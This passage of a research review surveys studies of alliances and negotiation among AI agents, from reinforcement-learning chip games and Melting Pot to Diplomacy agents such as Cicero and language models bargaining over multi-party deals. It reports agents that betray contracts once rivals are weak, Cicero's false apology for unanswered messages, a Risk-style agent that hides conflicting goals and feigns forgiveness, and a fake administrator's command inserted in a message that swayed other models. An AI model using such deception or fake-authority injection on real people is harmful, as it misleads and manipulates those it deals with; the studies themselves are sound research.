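Hughes and colleagues next let agents propose contracts. On each turn an agent could name a partner, the move it wanted from that partner and the move it promised in return. If two agents made matching proposals, the game allowed them only the moves they had agreed on. When only two of the three agents could sign contracts, they consistently shared the prize and left the third with nothing. When all three could sign, they competed to be in the winning pair, and their earnings swung back and forth during training. Contracts had solved the problem of trust, but any two agents could again exclude the third, as in the split game.

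In a looser version, agents could break contracts. An agent had six turns to keep its promise, and the penalty for failing equalled the value of the whole prize. At first this discouraged contracts altogether. Agents that were still moving almost at random broke whatever they signed, so they learned that signing was bad before they were able to keep a promise. The researchers got around this by forcing agents to propose certain contracts at least half the time during training. The agents first signed agreements to throw chips away, and later agreements to exchange them. In the end two of them usually shared the prize, though they gave fewer chips than under strict enforcement.

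The agents learned to use contracts, but people had designed the contracts, the penalties and the forced practice. The experiment doesn't show how such arrangements could arise among agents that start without them.

### Testing agents on strangers

An agent can score well with its training partners and still have all of these weaknesses. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) therefore tested agents with partners they had never met. Melting Pot had 21 small game worlds, most with about eight players. Agents trained together in a world for a billion steps each. They then stopped learning and played alongside unfamiliar programs in about 85 test situations set in the same worlds.

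In some tests the newly trained agents were the majority and had to cope with a few unfamiliar agents. In others they were the minority and had to adapt to the majority's habits. A third kind of test filled every place with copies of one agent, to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it did. Some agents that did well in mixed groups failed this third test because each had learned one specialised job and relied on others to do the rest.

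Leibo and colleagues also trained some agents to maximise the whole group's reward instead of their own. In two of the worlds these agents did about as well in training as the selfish ones, but with strangers they scored closer to agents that acted at random. They had practised only with cooperators and never learned to deal with anyone who exploited them. Overall they did worse than selfish agents, but they were the only ones that did clearly better than chance in Clean Up, where players earn rewards by picking berries that stop growing unless someone cleans the river.

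The strangers usually earned more alongside agents trained on the group's reward. This is good for the group but may not suit an owner who wants an agent to bargain on their behalf. Melting Pot also didn't include communication in language, so it could not test the promises and persuasion that most real alliances depend on.

### Cooperative AI and cooperative game theory

Meanwhile, researchers argued that AI research should focus much more on cooperation. Dafoe and colleagues found in a citation count that 10 to 15 percent of the multi-agent work cited in machine learning papers concerned games of pure conflict, compared with 2 percent in economics. Such games are very rare with more than two players, because some pair can usually gain by cooperating. Dafoe and colleagues proposed studying four things that cooperation needs: understanding of other agents, communication with them, believable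 commitments, and institutions such as norms and legal systems.

Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, focuses on the worst outcomes, including war and extortion between parties with very powerful AI. Political scientists explain wars between rational states by their inability to trust a settlement, their private information, or a prize that they can't divide. Clifton argues that AI could weaken the last explanation. Suppose two countries both want a territory worth 100, one has a 60 percent chance of winning a war for it, and war would do 20 worth of damage to each. If they fight, they end up with 40 and 20 on average. If they both trust a simulation of the war and let one run of it decide who gets the territory, they end up with 60 and 40 on average, but the loser still has to accept the result. Clifton also warns of commitment races, in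 which each side rushes to bind itself to a demand before the other does, and both may end up bound to incompatible demands.

Making each agent serve human interests does not by itself solve these problems. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two agents that jointly provide a service for people, each choosing a quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower choice. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus of 4 for choosing the lower number, or 2 if they tie. When both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. Because an agent can gain in the same way from any tie above 0, the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0 and get 2 each. People then get the worst possible service, even though both agents' goals were close to theirs.

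Conitzer and Oesterheld also distinguish "cooperative AI" from cooperative game theory. Cooperative game theory, the source of the core and the Shapley value, assumes that a coalition's agreements are enforced and covers which coalitions form and what they do. Researchers in cooperative AI look for ways that agents can reach good outcomes together, often when nothing enforces their promises, and most of the theory they use comes from noncooperative game theory. Bachrach and colleagues' experiment belongs to both fields, while Hughes and colleagues started without enforcement and then had to add it. Cooperation is not always the goal, and Conitzer and Oesterheld note that people generally want firms and their pricing programs to compete.

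Dafoe and colleagues' paper led to the creation of the $15 million Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports this research. In 2025 the foundation published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report by Hammond, Chan and colleagues. Its many contributors included Clifton, Conitzer and Oesterheld.

### What language models changed

The learning agents of 2020 started each game with no knowledge of bargaining. They needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn one set of rules and could make only the offers programmers had listed. A language-model agent can read the rules of an unfamiliar game and make a reasoned offer in the first round, because it was trained on people's writing about deals, threats and promises. In Qian and colleagues' three-player games, language models that traded coloured chips did about as well as people. Models from different developers also share some conventions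 because they are trained on the same kinds of text, unlike agents trained in separate self-play runs.

Joining an alliance is risky even for an agent that knows what one is. Most of the language models in Kundu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma defected against an agent they knew nothing about, much as the learners in the game Gifting discarded their chips. Meta's Cicero played Diplomacy by combining a language model with strategies from self-play. The game's seven players negotiate in private, and no rule makes them keep their promises.

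## 2019 to 2026: Diplomacy as a test of alliance and betrayal

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each running one of the great powers of Europe on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. A player can keep one army or fleet for each supply centre it controls. Each player starts with three or four centres, and a player who reaches 18 wins. If nobody does, the surviving players can agree to a draw, or the game ends at a set date.

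After each round of private talks, the players submit their orders at the same time, and all the orders take effect together. Nothing enforces their promises, and by the time a player sees that an ally has broken one, it is too late to respond that turn.

Players need allies because all units are equally strong, and an attack succeeds only if more units back it than back the defender. If a German army in Munich attacks a French army in Burgundy alone, the sides are equal and neither army moves. If an Italian army in Marseilles uses its turn to support the attack, Germany has two units against one and the French army must retreat. A player with three or four units and several neighbours can seldom attack on one border and defend all the others, so it needs other players to support it or at least leave it alone. Since only one player can win outright, each ally also has a reason to turn on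 the other eventually.

### Deals, deal-breakers and punishment

Researchers have written programs for Diplomacy since the 1980s. The first major improvement came in 2019, when a neural network called DipNet learned to imitate the moves in a large collection of human games. DipNet played no-press Diplomacy, a version without messages. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) gave two ways of making deals to a later no-press agent, which had also improved through reinforcement learning.

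In the first, called Mutual Proposal, two players can agree only on peace for the coming turn, and the peace holds if both propose it. Neither may then move into the other's provinces or supply centres, or help anyone else do so. In the second, called Propose-Choose, an agent can offer each other player a contract that lists what both players' units will do next turn. Each agent then picks one contract from those it has offered or received, and two agents have a deal only if they pick the same one. An agent that asks for too much will lose its partner to a better offer, as in the split game.

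To find good contracts, the agents simulate the next turn many times and estimate each side's chance of winning. They compare contracts using Nash's rule, taking each side's chance of winning without a deal as its disagreement point.

When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents under Propose-Choose and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The advantage grew with the number of agents they could make deals with.

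Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. The simplest of these agents signed contracts and ignored them. A more careful type calculated its most profitable response on the assumption that its partner would keep the contract, and that response was often a betrayal. Agents of the careful type won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

The researchers tried two defences. In the milder one, an agent that had been cheated refused all further deals with the cheat. In the stronger one, it also tried to stop the cheat from winning, by choosing moves that maximised its own chance of winning minus the cheat's. Suppose one move gives the victim a 20 percent chance of winning and the cheat 30 percent, while another gives them 18 and 10 percent. The victim chooses the second move because it scores 8, while the first scores −10. When most players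 punished in this way, the deal-breakers won less often than the punishers did. Punishers treat one another as the original negotiators did, so they keep the full benefit of deals as long as nobody cheats.

A cleverer cheat can wait. Kramár and colleagues tuned an agent to play against six punishers and break its word only when it would gain a lot and the others had become too weak to hit back:

| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
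|---|---|---|
| Contracts it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn when it first cheated | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of the games in which it cheated | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| How much more often than a punisher it won overall | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Across all games, the agent's advantage was tiny. It won more than half of the games in which it cheated, while an average player wins at most one in seven, but it cheated only when its rivals were already weak, and it would have won some of those games anyway.

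Punishment achieved this without a court, and the rules of Diplomacy made it easier. Players can see every betrayal and usually have many turns left to retaliate. Punishment is harder when a side deal is secret or the parties deal only once. The victim also gives something up to punish a cheat, while everyone else benefits from the cheat's defeat. Kramár and colleagues found that agents could therefore gain by no longer punishing, so a group of punishers might slowly abandon the practice if its members kept learning.

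### How Cicero planned and talked

Kramár and colleagues' agents could exchange only formal contracts, but Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, negotiated with people in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues explain in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* that self-play alone would not have been enough, because an earlier agent trained that way did not behave as human allies expected. The researchers had records of 125,261 online games to learn from, including 40,408 with messages.

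Each turn, Cicero first predicted what every player would do, given the board and the conversations so far. A program that only imitates people is easy to trick at this step. Meta's *CICERO* (2022) describes a player who writes that he is glad Cicero has agreed to move its unit out of Paris. In human games, people write this only after such an agreement, so an imitator might leave Paris even if it had not agreed to and leaving was a blunder.

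The second step corrected these predictions with a planning method called piKL, which favours moves that pay off but stays close to what people do. Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, give a version in which the probability of a move a is proportional to

τ(a)^β × exp(Q(a))

where τ(a) is the probability that a person would make the move, Q(a) is how much it is worth against the other players' likely moves, and β sets how much human habits count. Suppose people hold their position 70 percent of the time and attack 30 percent, and attacking is worth 1 point more. With β equal to 1, the probability of attacking rises from 30 to 54 percent. A move that people never make stays at zero, however good it is. The method repeats this for all seven players many times, because a change in one player's likely move alters what the others' moves are worth.

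From the result, Cicero formed an intent, which combined the move it currently planned to make with a move for the player it was about to write to. For that player, it picked the plausible move that would help Cicero most. In the third step, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters wrote several possible messages to fit the intent. If Cicero, playing Italy, planned to enter Bulgaria with Austria's help, the model might write a message asking Austria to support the move.

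To teach the model to do this, Bakhtin and colleagues needed human messages labelled with the plans behind them. The moves people made were unreliable labels, because players sometimes lied or later changed their plans. So the team trained a second model on exchanges that seemed truthful, and had it estimate, for each message, what the two players would have done if the conversation had stopped there. On a small test set, the labels produced this way matched the messages 97 percent of the time.

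Finally, filters removed messages that were nonsensical, contradicted the intent or would have hurt Cicero's position. Even before filtering, experts judged 93 percent of the messages in 126 test situations consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76 percent for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board. They judged 87 percent consistent with the state of the game, compared with 62 percent for the other model.

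Meta entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022 without telling the other players that it was a program. Cicero sent 5,277 messages, scored more than twice the human average and finished in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Diplomacy AI can negotiate, persuade and cooperate*, the researchers thought Cicero's mistakes did not expose it because players were short of time and people make similar mistakes.

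### Was it honest, and did talking help it win?

Soon after the announcement, *Human-level full-press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* reported that Cicero was apparently more honest than most human players. The design gives some reason to expect this, because Cicero based its messages on moves it planned to make. But it revised its plan after every message it sent or received, and played the latest version. It could therefore promise Austria support it planned to give, then change its plan after a message from Russia and break the promise.

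Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tested Cicero's honesty and persuasiveness in 24 games. Two to four people played in each game, and copies of Cicero filled the other places. This time the players knew that programs were present. Before each round of talks, people entered the orders they planned to give. A suggestion counted as successful persuasion if the player who received it had not planned the move but then made it. Software compared messages with orders to find broken commitments.

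| Sender and receiver | Messages with a broken commitment | Suggestions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke its word to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other, which supports the claim that it was relatively honest. The exact rates are less certain, because only about half of the commitments the software flagged as broken had actually been broken. The software also could not detect when a player agreed to a general alliance and then betrayed it.

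Players were more suspicious of Cicero than of one another, marking 14.4 percent of its messages as lies and 7.1 percent of other people's. They were poor at detecting lies, however, and caught only five of the 45 that people admitted telling one another. They also lied more often to the program, admitting to lies in about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero and 2 percent of those to other people, based on Wongkamjan and colleagues' counts.

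Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 99 of the 168 places and would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally good. The comparison by country is better evidence of its skill. As Austria, Cicero finished with an average of 7.9 supply centres, compared with 1.0 for people. As Turkey, it averaged 6.9, compared with 1.1 for people. The gap was much smaller for Italy, where Cicero averaged 4.1 and people averaged 3.9.

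People were about twice as good as Cicero at changing another person's plans, so persuasion does not explain this success. The psychologist and computer scientist Jonathan Gratch had raised the same doubt when Cicero appeared, in USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy*. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the effect of Cicero's messages in 180 games between copies of it, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. In some games the three used normal English, in others only the parts about moves got through, and in the rest the software replaced their messages with random ones from old games. The best condition gained a player only 0.2 supply centres over random messages, a difference that could easily be chance, while playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8.

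This seems to conflict with Kramár and colleagues' finding that deals more than doubled an agent's wins. One likely reason for the difference is that the deals in their study were binding and fixed every unit's move, while a copy of Cicero can already predict much of what another copy will do. The result also doesn't show that Cicero could have stayed silent when playing with people, who might have refused to work with a player that never answered.

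### What an expert player learned

In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, describes how it avoided lying. When Cicero planned to attack a player, every honest message it could write would have warned the victim. Its filters rejected all of these messages, so Cicero stopped writing to that player. It also stopped writing to some allies who had turned down its plan and suggested a worse one.

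If Cicero still had a use for an ally after leaving their message unanswered, it often opened the next round by apologising for not having seen the message in time. Its language model had learned this excuse from people, who write it after a silence. The excuse was false, but it often worked if Cicero used it only once on a given player. Cicero's training kept its messages consistent with its planned moves but did not make it honest about anything else. A count of broken promises would not include the silence or the excuse.

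Zijlstra also played against Diplodocus, a Meta program for the version of Diplomacy in which players can't send messages. In one game, Diplodocus played Italy and he played Austria. Diplodocus moved into one of his home supply centres, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built two fleets, which he took as a sign of good intentions, and repeatedly ordered its units to support his where they needed no help. He read this as an offer of alliance and left himself a little exposed, and Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

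In another game, Diplodocus played England and abandoned its whole homeland, the only place a power can build new units. It later recaptured it and finished in a very strong position. As Germany, it built fleets and left its border with France weakly defended, which worked because most French players did not see a German navy as a threat to them.

When he is under attack, Zijlstra now heads for easily defended areas such as Scandinavia instead of protecting his home centres no matter what. He still won't copy the German opening. He suspects it would improve his average result, but it depends entirely on France staying friendly, and he dislikes losing a game he could have played safely.

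### Language models without special training

Cicero could only play Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) introduces software that lets any language model play the full game, including the negotiations. The software describes the board in text, lists the legal moves, and keeps a private diary for each player, which records that player's goals and view of each rival, from enemy to ally.

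Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small open model. A model's score combined how long it survived, how many supply centres it held and, if it won, how early. OpenAI's o3 came first with 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with 39.5. The lowest score was 29.4, for Gemma 3 12B. The leaders' margins of error were about 3 points, so their order means little. Much stronger models have appeared since, and these scores are a poor guide to how well they would play.

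Good relations with the other players may have held o3 back. They stayed friendly towards it even as its army grew, while they came to dislike Kimi-K2. When Duffy and colleagues removed negotiation from the game, o3's lead over Kimi-K2 widened from 0.65 to 3.1 points. The researchers suggest that o3 had been reluctant to take territory from its allies.

They also used GPT-4o to find promises in four models' messages and check them against the orders that followed. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 percent of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51 percent. The four models broke 10 to 30 percent of their promises to stay out of a conflict, but 66 to 76 percent of their promises to support another player.

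Duffy and colleagues think this shows that the models understand which promises require a sacrifice. But errors in writing orders could explain much of it. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but has to write a correct order to give support, and the models often got support orders wrong. The standard instructions also listed the ways a model could support its own units, but left it to work out how to support another player's. A model that tried to help its ally and failed would still be counted as having betrayed it.

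Kimi-K2 treated its neighbours differently in two games. In the first, it played France and threatened to invade Italy, played by Devstral-Small, unless Italy pulled back its armies. Italy did everything France asked, but France invaded anyway about a year and a half later in game time. In its diary, it described the advance on Rome as preparation for further expansion.

In the second, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3 as Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Turkey gave it up although it could have defended itself. Russia took the city and then attacked Ankara as well. By autumn 1905 Turkey had no supply centres left. Kimi-K2 then agreed to disband its last fleet and gave Russia information about Italy's plans as a parting gesture.

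Duffy and colleagues conclude that the model bullies weak opponents and submits to strong ones. Two games are too few to establish this, particularly as the model played a different country in each. Giving in didn't protect either victim, since both attackers took the concession and kept attacking.

The models were also open to manipulation. In a separate test, every other player regarded Turkey as an enemy, and Turkey had one round of talks to win them over. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A message containing a fake administrator's command improved the other players' attitudes more than twice as much as the best ordinary method. The targets were all copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, so other models may be harder to fool.

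### Training on Diplomacy

Small language models play Diplomacy much better after training on the game. A player may have up to 34 units with about 26 possible orders each, which makes far too many combinations to compare. So Xu and colleagues built DipLLM, a program that chooses an order for one unit at a time, taking into account the orders already chosen. They trained it on games played by DipNet, giving more weight to the orders that a piKL search rated highly.

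The language model needed both training and choosing one order at a time to score above an equal share of the points. Xu and colleagues divided each game's points in proportion to the square of each player's supply centre count, so seven equal players would get 14.3 percent each. Against six copies of DipNet, the untrained model scored 0.2 percent when it chose all its orders at once. Training alone raised this to 0.8 percent, and choosing one order at a time without training raised it to 9.9 percent. With both changes, the model scored 29.4 percent.

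In games against a mix of programs, DipLLM won 22.3 percent of the time and Cicero 20.5 percent, and Xu and colleagues estimate that DipLLM needed only 1.5 percent as much training data. Cicero played those games without its planning step, but DipLLM still won more than its share against Cicero with planning on. Players couldn't exchange messages in any of the games, so DipLLM beat Cicero at tactics, where Cicero was already strongest, and the results don't show whether DipLLM could negotiate.

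Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label messages from about 4,000 human games with eight tactics: discussing moves, sharing information about other players, giving reasons, building rapport, apologising, offering personal thoughts, paying compliments and reassuring. Players who used any of these tactics tended to gain more supply centres that game year. The correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24. A program given only the tactics correctly predicted whether a player would gain centres about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

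Success may also cause some of the talk, since a player with several allies has more to discuss. Li and colleagues partly controlled for this by comparing players with the same number of supply centres, and eventual winners still used the tactics more often than losers.

Li and colleagues then had three small language models write replies at 1,000 points in the human games. All three offered fewer personal thoughts and less reassurance than people did. The model furthest from human style was one trained to reason about mathematics and code. Further training on 18,420 messages from people who were gaining supply centres at the time brought every model closer to the human pattern, especially in building rapport, paying compliments and apologising. The models wrote only single replies and never played a game, so the researchers could not tell whether the more human style would have won the models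 allies.

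## 2023 to 2026: language models in negotiations among many parties

In most negotiations outside games, the parties bargain over terms, such as who pays for a project, rather than over army moves as in Diplomacy. Each party cares more about some terms than others. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a role-play exercise from negotiation courses to test language models in this kind of negotiation.

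In one version, a company wants to build a coastal sports complex in Scotland. It negotiates with the ministry that would help pay for it, an environmental group, a workers' union, the city's governor and neighbouring cities. The six parties must settle five issues: the size of the government grant, where to build, how much to protect the environment, how much to compensate the other cities, and how many jobs to reserve for union members. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

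Every party has a secret score for each option. The company, for example, gets 35 points for a grant of £2 billion, 29 for £1.5 billion and nothing if there is no grant. Its threshold is 55 points in total, below which it prefers no deal. A deal passes if it meets the thresholds of at least five parties, including the company and the ministry, which can each veto it. In the standard game, 55 of the 720 possible deals pass and 12 meet every party's threshold.

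The company's agent opens with its ideal deal. The agents then take a total of 24 turns, supporting earlier deals or proposing new ones, and the company's agent proposes the final deal. Its proposals passed in 81 percent of games when GPT-4 played every party and in 20 percent when GPT-3.5 did. GPT-3.5 often got the arithmetic wrong, and about a fifth of its proposals fell below its own threshold. When GPT-3.5 played only the company and GPT-4 played the other five parties, the success rate was 50 percent.

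GPT-4's success rate depended heavily on its instructions. It succeeded in 25 percent of games without guidance on how to reason, and in 81 percent when Abdelnabi and colleagues told it to guess the others' preferences, choose a deal and plan its next turn. When they also told it to score earlier deals and draft three candidates, success fell to 15 percent, because agents tended to pick the deals that suited them best.

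Agreement became harder as the number of parties grew. GPT-4 satisfied every party in 90 percent of games with three parties, 66 percent with five and 33 percent with six.

### Greedy and hostile parties

In these games, Abdelnabi and colleagues instructed every agent to seek a compromise. They then made some agents greedy, telling them to get as much as they could while still aiming for a deal. In other games, they made one agent hostile. It scored more if the talks failed, and they instructed it to isolate one party by pushing for deals that party would oppose but others might support. The other agents had no information about this.

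| Change from the compromising game | Final deals that passed |
|---|---|
| None | 81% |
| Two parties that benefit from the project are greedy | 65% |
| One party that wants restrictions on the project is greedy | 57% |
| The company is greedy | 27% |
| One party is hostile and picks its own target | 63% |
| One party is hostile and has an assigned target | 58% |

Agents that were trying to compromise sometimes gave a greedy party too much. In one game, the parties had come to support the greedy party's demand for environmental improvements, which were worth nothing to the company. The company's agent proposed a final deal that it calculated would earn the company 49 points, 6 below its threshold. It seems to have counted on a 10-point bonus that the company would receive if everyone agreed.

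A hostile agent that chose its own target often revealed itself because its proposals differed so much from the majority's, and the other agents tended to stay with the majority. A hostile agent with an assigned target did more damage when it shared the preferences of the company and the ministry, because the three then formed a powerful coalition and the target scored less in the final deal.

It is hard to say how much of the fall in agreements the sabotage caused, because the rule for agreement was also stricter when a hostile party was present. A deal then had to satisfy all five of the other parties, while normally it needed any five of the six, including the company and the ministry. Some deals that passed in the compromising game would have failed under the stricter rule even without sabotage. Each version also had only about 20 games, so the difference between 63 and 58 percent is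 a single game.

### One agent does as well as six

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, repeated the test with other models and pointed out that the agents never vote. Software counts a party as accepting the final deal if the deal reaches that party's threshold. Only the company's agent chooses the final deal, so the other five can affect the outcome only by persuading it to choose a different one.

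They therefore tried leaving the other five out. The company's agent read the usual description of the game, thought about the opening deal and proposed a final one without exchanging any messages. GPT-4o mini succeeded in nine of ten games this way, compared with eight of ten after a full negotiation. Qwen 2.5 32B also found a passing deal by itself.

The description explains much of this. The company learns from it that other cities want compensation, so it can guess that offering 300 million dollars is safer than offering nothing and cheaper than offering 600 million. An agent choosing at random would still usually fail, because only 77 of the 720 deals in the standard game pass, or about one in nine, according to García and colleagues, who corrected an error in the original count.

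A high score on this test therefore shows that a model can work out a compromise from a description, but it is weak evidence that the model can bargain. The parties also have little reason to keep talking once they find a passing deal, because 62 of the 77 passing deals can't be changed to help one party without hurting another. García and colleagues recommend real votes and a game that an agent can't win alone.

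Messages may still have an effect despite this result. A company that can find a good deal by itself may choose a worse one after listening to a greedy party, as seems to have happened in some of Abdelnabi and colleagues' games.

### When the agents really vote

In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five parties negotiate over five issues and vote on every proposal. A deal passes if four of them, including the proposer, accept it. The same parties then negotiate again over a new project. One of them secretly wants every negotiation to fail.

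In the games with voting, the highest agreement rate went with the worst bargaining. When GPT-5.4 mini answered without first reasoning at length, it reached agreement in 99.5 percent of the baseline games, but its rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than it would have got with no deal, was 67.8 percent. With reasoning, its agreement rate fell slightly, to 95.5 percent, and its invalid rate fell to 14.7 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which also reasoned first, had an agreement rate of 94.5 percent and an invalid rate of 0.5 percent.

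Sarker and colleagues also had agents rate how far they trusted each of the others after every game. In one method, an agent reports each party's good and bad acts, such as a confirmed compromise or an unexplained change of position. With g good acts and b bad ones, the basic trust score is

(g + 1) / (g + b + 2)

Three good acts and one bad one give a score of 0.67, and a party with no record starts at 0.5. The full method also gives older evidence less weight. An agent carried only these scores from one game to the next.

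The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but this alone didn't significantly increase the number of agreements. Agreements rose, by up to 23 percentage points, only when the instructions explained how to use the scores when proposing and voting. The scores are also useful only if the saboteur can't change its name.

In Ali (2026), *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, the weak point is the choice of what to put to a vote. Three agents each represent a group. One requests a plan, another makes the only offer, and all three vote. In one game, the proposer could choose among these payoffs:

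| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested plan | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Other compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
| Plan the proposer offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| No deal | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The rules required a unanimous vote. The requesting group's agent rejected 33 points, so the proposer's group got 41 instead of 57. A record of the vote would show only that the requesting group had blocked a deal, even though it had asked for a plan that helped everyone.

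Qwen3-Next-80B played all three groups in 60 games, and only six ended in agreement on a plan that benefited everyone. Ali then replayed each game, adding only a display that showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, and agreements rose to 31. In both versions, the proposer had a reminder that it needed all three votes. Across the two versions, the voters approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the group that stood to lose rejected each of the other 83.

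Two of the four plans always helped everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them about half the time. The extra display only raised Qwen to that level. In Baron and Ferejohn's model of majority bargaining, a proposer first works out what each member would vote for. Qwen mostly failed to do this, even though it had all the numbers.

Ali also compared voting rules, using GPT-4.1 in 12 games with conflicting interests. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, and every one left at least one group worse off than no deal. Under unanimity, only two of 24 passed, and both were good for everyone. The veto protected the group that the other two could have outvoted, but mostly by blocking deals, which left all three groups with only their fallbacks.

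### Knowing what the other side wants

Knowing another party's preferences helps a bargainer only if it can use them to get a better deal. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, tested this with a buyer and a seller negotiating ten terms of a car purchase, including the price, model, colour and warranty. The two sides had different priorities, and in some negotiations one or both received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

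A seller that knows a buyer badly wants an SUV should agree to supply one in return for a higher price. The language model Qwen3-235B did not bargain this way. When only the seller had a list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72 and the seller's fell from 0.45 to 0.40, on a scale where 0 is as good as walking away and 1 is ideal. The buyer's gain is well beyond what chance would explain, but the seller's loss is less certain. The share of negotiations that failed also rose, from 13 to 22 percent.

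The language model had interpreted the list correctly: by the middle of the talks, more than 70 percent of what informed buyers wrote in their private reasoning about the seller's main priorities was correct. Informed sellers also identified the buyer's priorities, but they used the information mainly to please the buyer. The final price differed by no more than about 1,000 dollars between cases where the seller gave way on the model or interior and cases where the buyer did. The opening price predicted the final price much better than the importance either side placed on price.

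Cosentino and colleagues next required both agents to write down, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Among informed agents, this raised the failure rate from 13 to 20 percent without making the deals more efficient. An agent could propose a sensible exchange, but the other would respond with a different, conflicting one.

With three or more parties, an agent would have to do this for each possible partner and also use one partner's offer to get a better one from another. A two-party test can't measure that, but an agent that gives things away to a single opponent is unlikely to do better when several are making demands.

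These findings may not apply to the best models. *PieArena* (2026) reports that leading language models negotiated at the level of MBA students. Some of its agents took an extra step before each message to track the state of the talks and plan ahead. Cosentino and colleagues tested two models from 2025. The studies by Ali and by Sarker and colleagues appeared in late 2026 but used small or older models. None of these last studies, including Cosentino's, can show the limits of the strongest models now available.

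### The same gains by different methods

A group's total can hide how each member bargains. In Qian and colleagues' chip-trading game for three players, people and GPT-4o captured similar shares of the largest possible gain, but they traded differently. These are the results for games with three colours of chip:

| | Share of possible gain | Proposer's average gain per accepted trade | Chips offered per chip requested in accepted trades |
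|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for. GPT-4o offered far more than it asked for, and other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted these offers.

The Bayesian agents were programs written for this game. They started with every possible set of values for the other players and ruled some out after each decision. Suppose an agent offers three green chips, worth 50 cents each to everyone, for two red ones. If the others have enough red chips and both refuse, the agent concludes that red chips are worth at least 75 cents to each of them, since otherwise the trade would have been profitable. It then chooses the offer with the highest expected gain for itself. The other players often rejected these offers, but the agents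 gained a lot from the ones that were accepted.

Accepting a trade early can also be a mistake. In one game, a player valued blue chips at 30 cents and red ones at 10. It swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. On the next turn another player offered ten blue for ten red, which would have earned $2.00, but the first player had only one red chip left. GPT-4o often missed better trades in this way.

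Every group in the experiment had only one type of player. If one copy of GPT-4o gave away too much, another copy received it, so the group's total didn't fall. In a mixed group, the generous agent's principal would bear the loss. The Bayesian agents might also do worse with other partners. They accept any profitable trade, but the experiments on majority bargaining found that people often refuse offers that seem unfair.

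### Alliances in Cooperate to Compete

Some of these differences appeared again when people and language models played in the same games. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, adapted the board game Risk for four players who can make private, non-binding deals. Ten of the map's 12 territories form four regions, and the other two control movement across the board. Each player has a secret goal of capturing two diagonally opposite regions, and the first to do so wins. There are only two such pairs, so at least two players always want the same pair, but players don't know who shares their goal.

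Players see only the territories they hold or border. On each turn, a player places new troops and can attack neighbours. It can also start one private conversation of up to eight messages, and place up to two troops on other players' territories to support them. This lets players offer troops in exchange for help, although nothing makes the recipient return the favour.

In one game between agents, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, then allied with both Blue and Green. It persuaded Blue to attack Green. When Blue later betrayed it, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue and renewed the alliance. It kept accepting Blue's support until turn 17, when it attacked Blue and won.

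O'Neill and colleagues had 40 students and faculty members play 82 games, each with one person and three agents. They then replayed the games from the same starting positions with an agent in the person's place. The "reference agents" were a random mix of six models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, some strong and some weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the strongest, also played from every position.

| | People | Reference agents | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
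|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Conversations that ended in a deal | 73.5% or 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Deals made without a counteroffer | 56.3% | 67.6% | 79.8% |
| Promises of troops given per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
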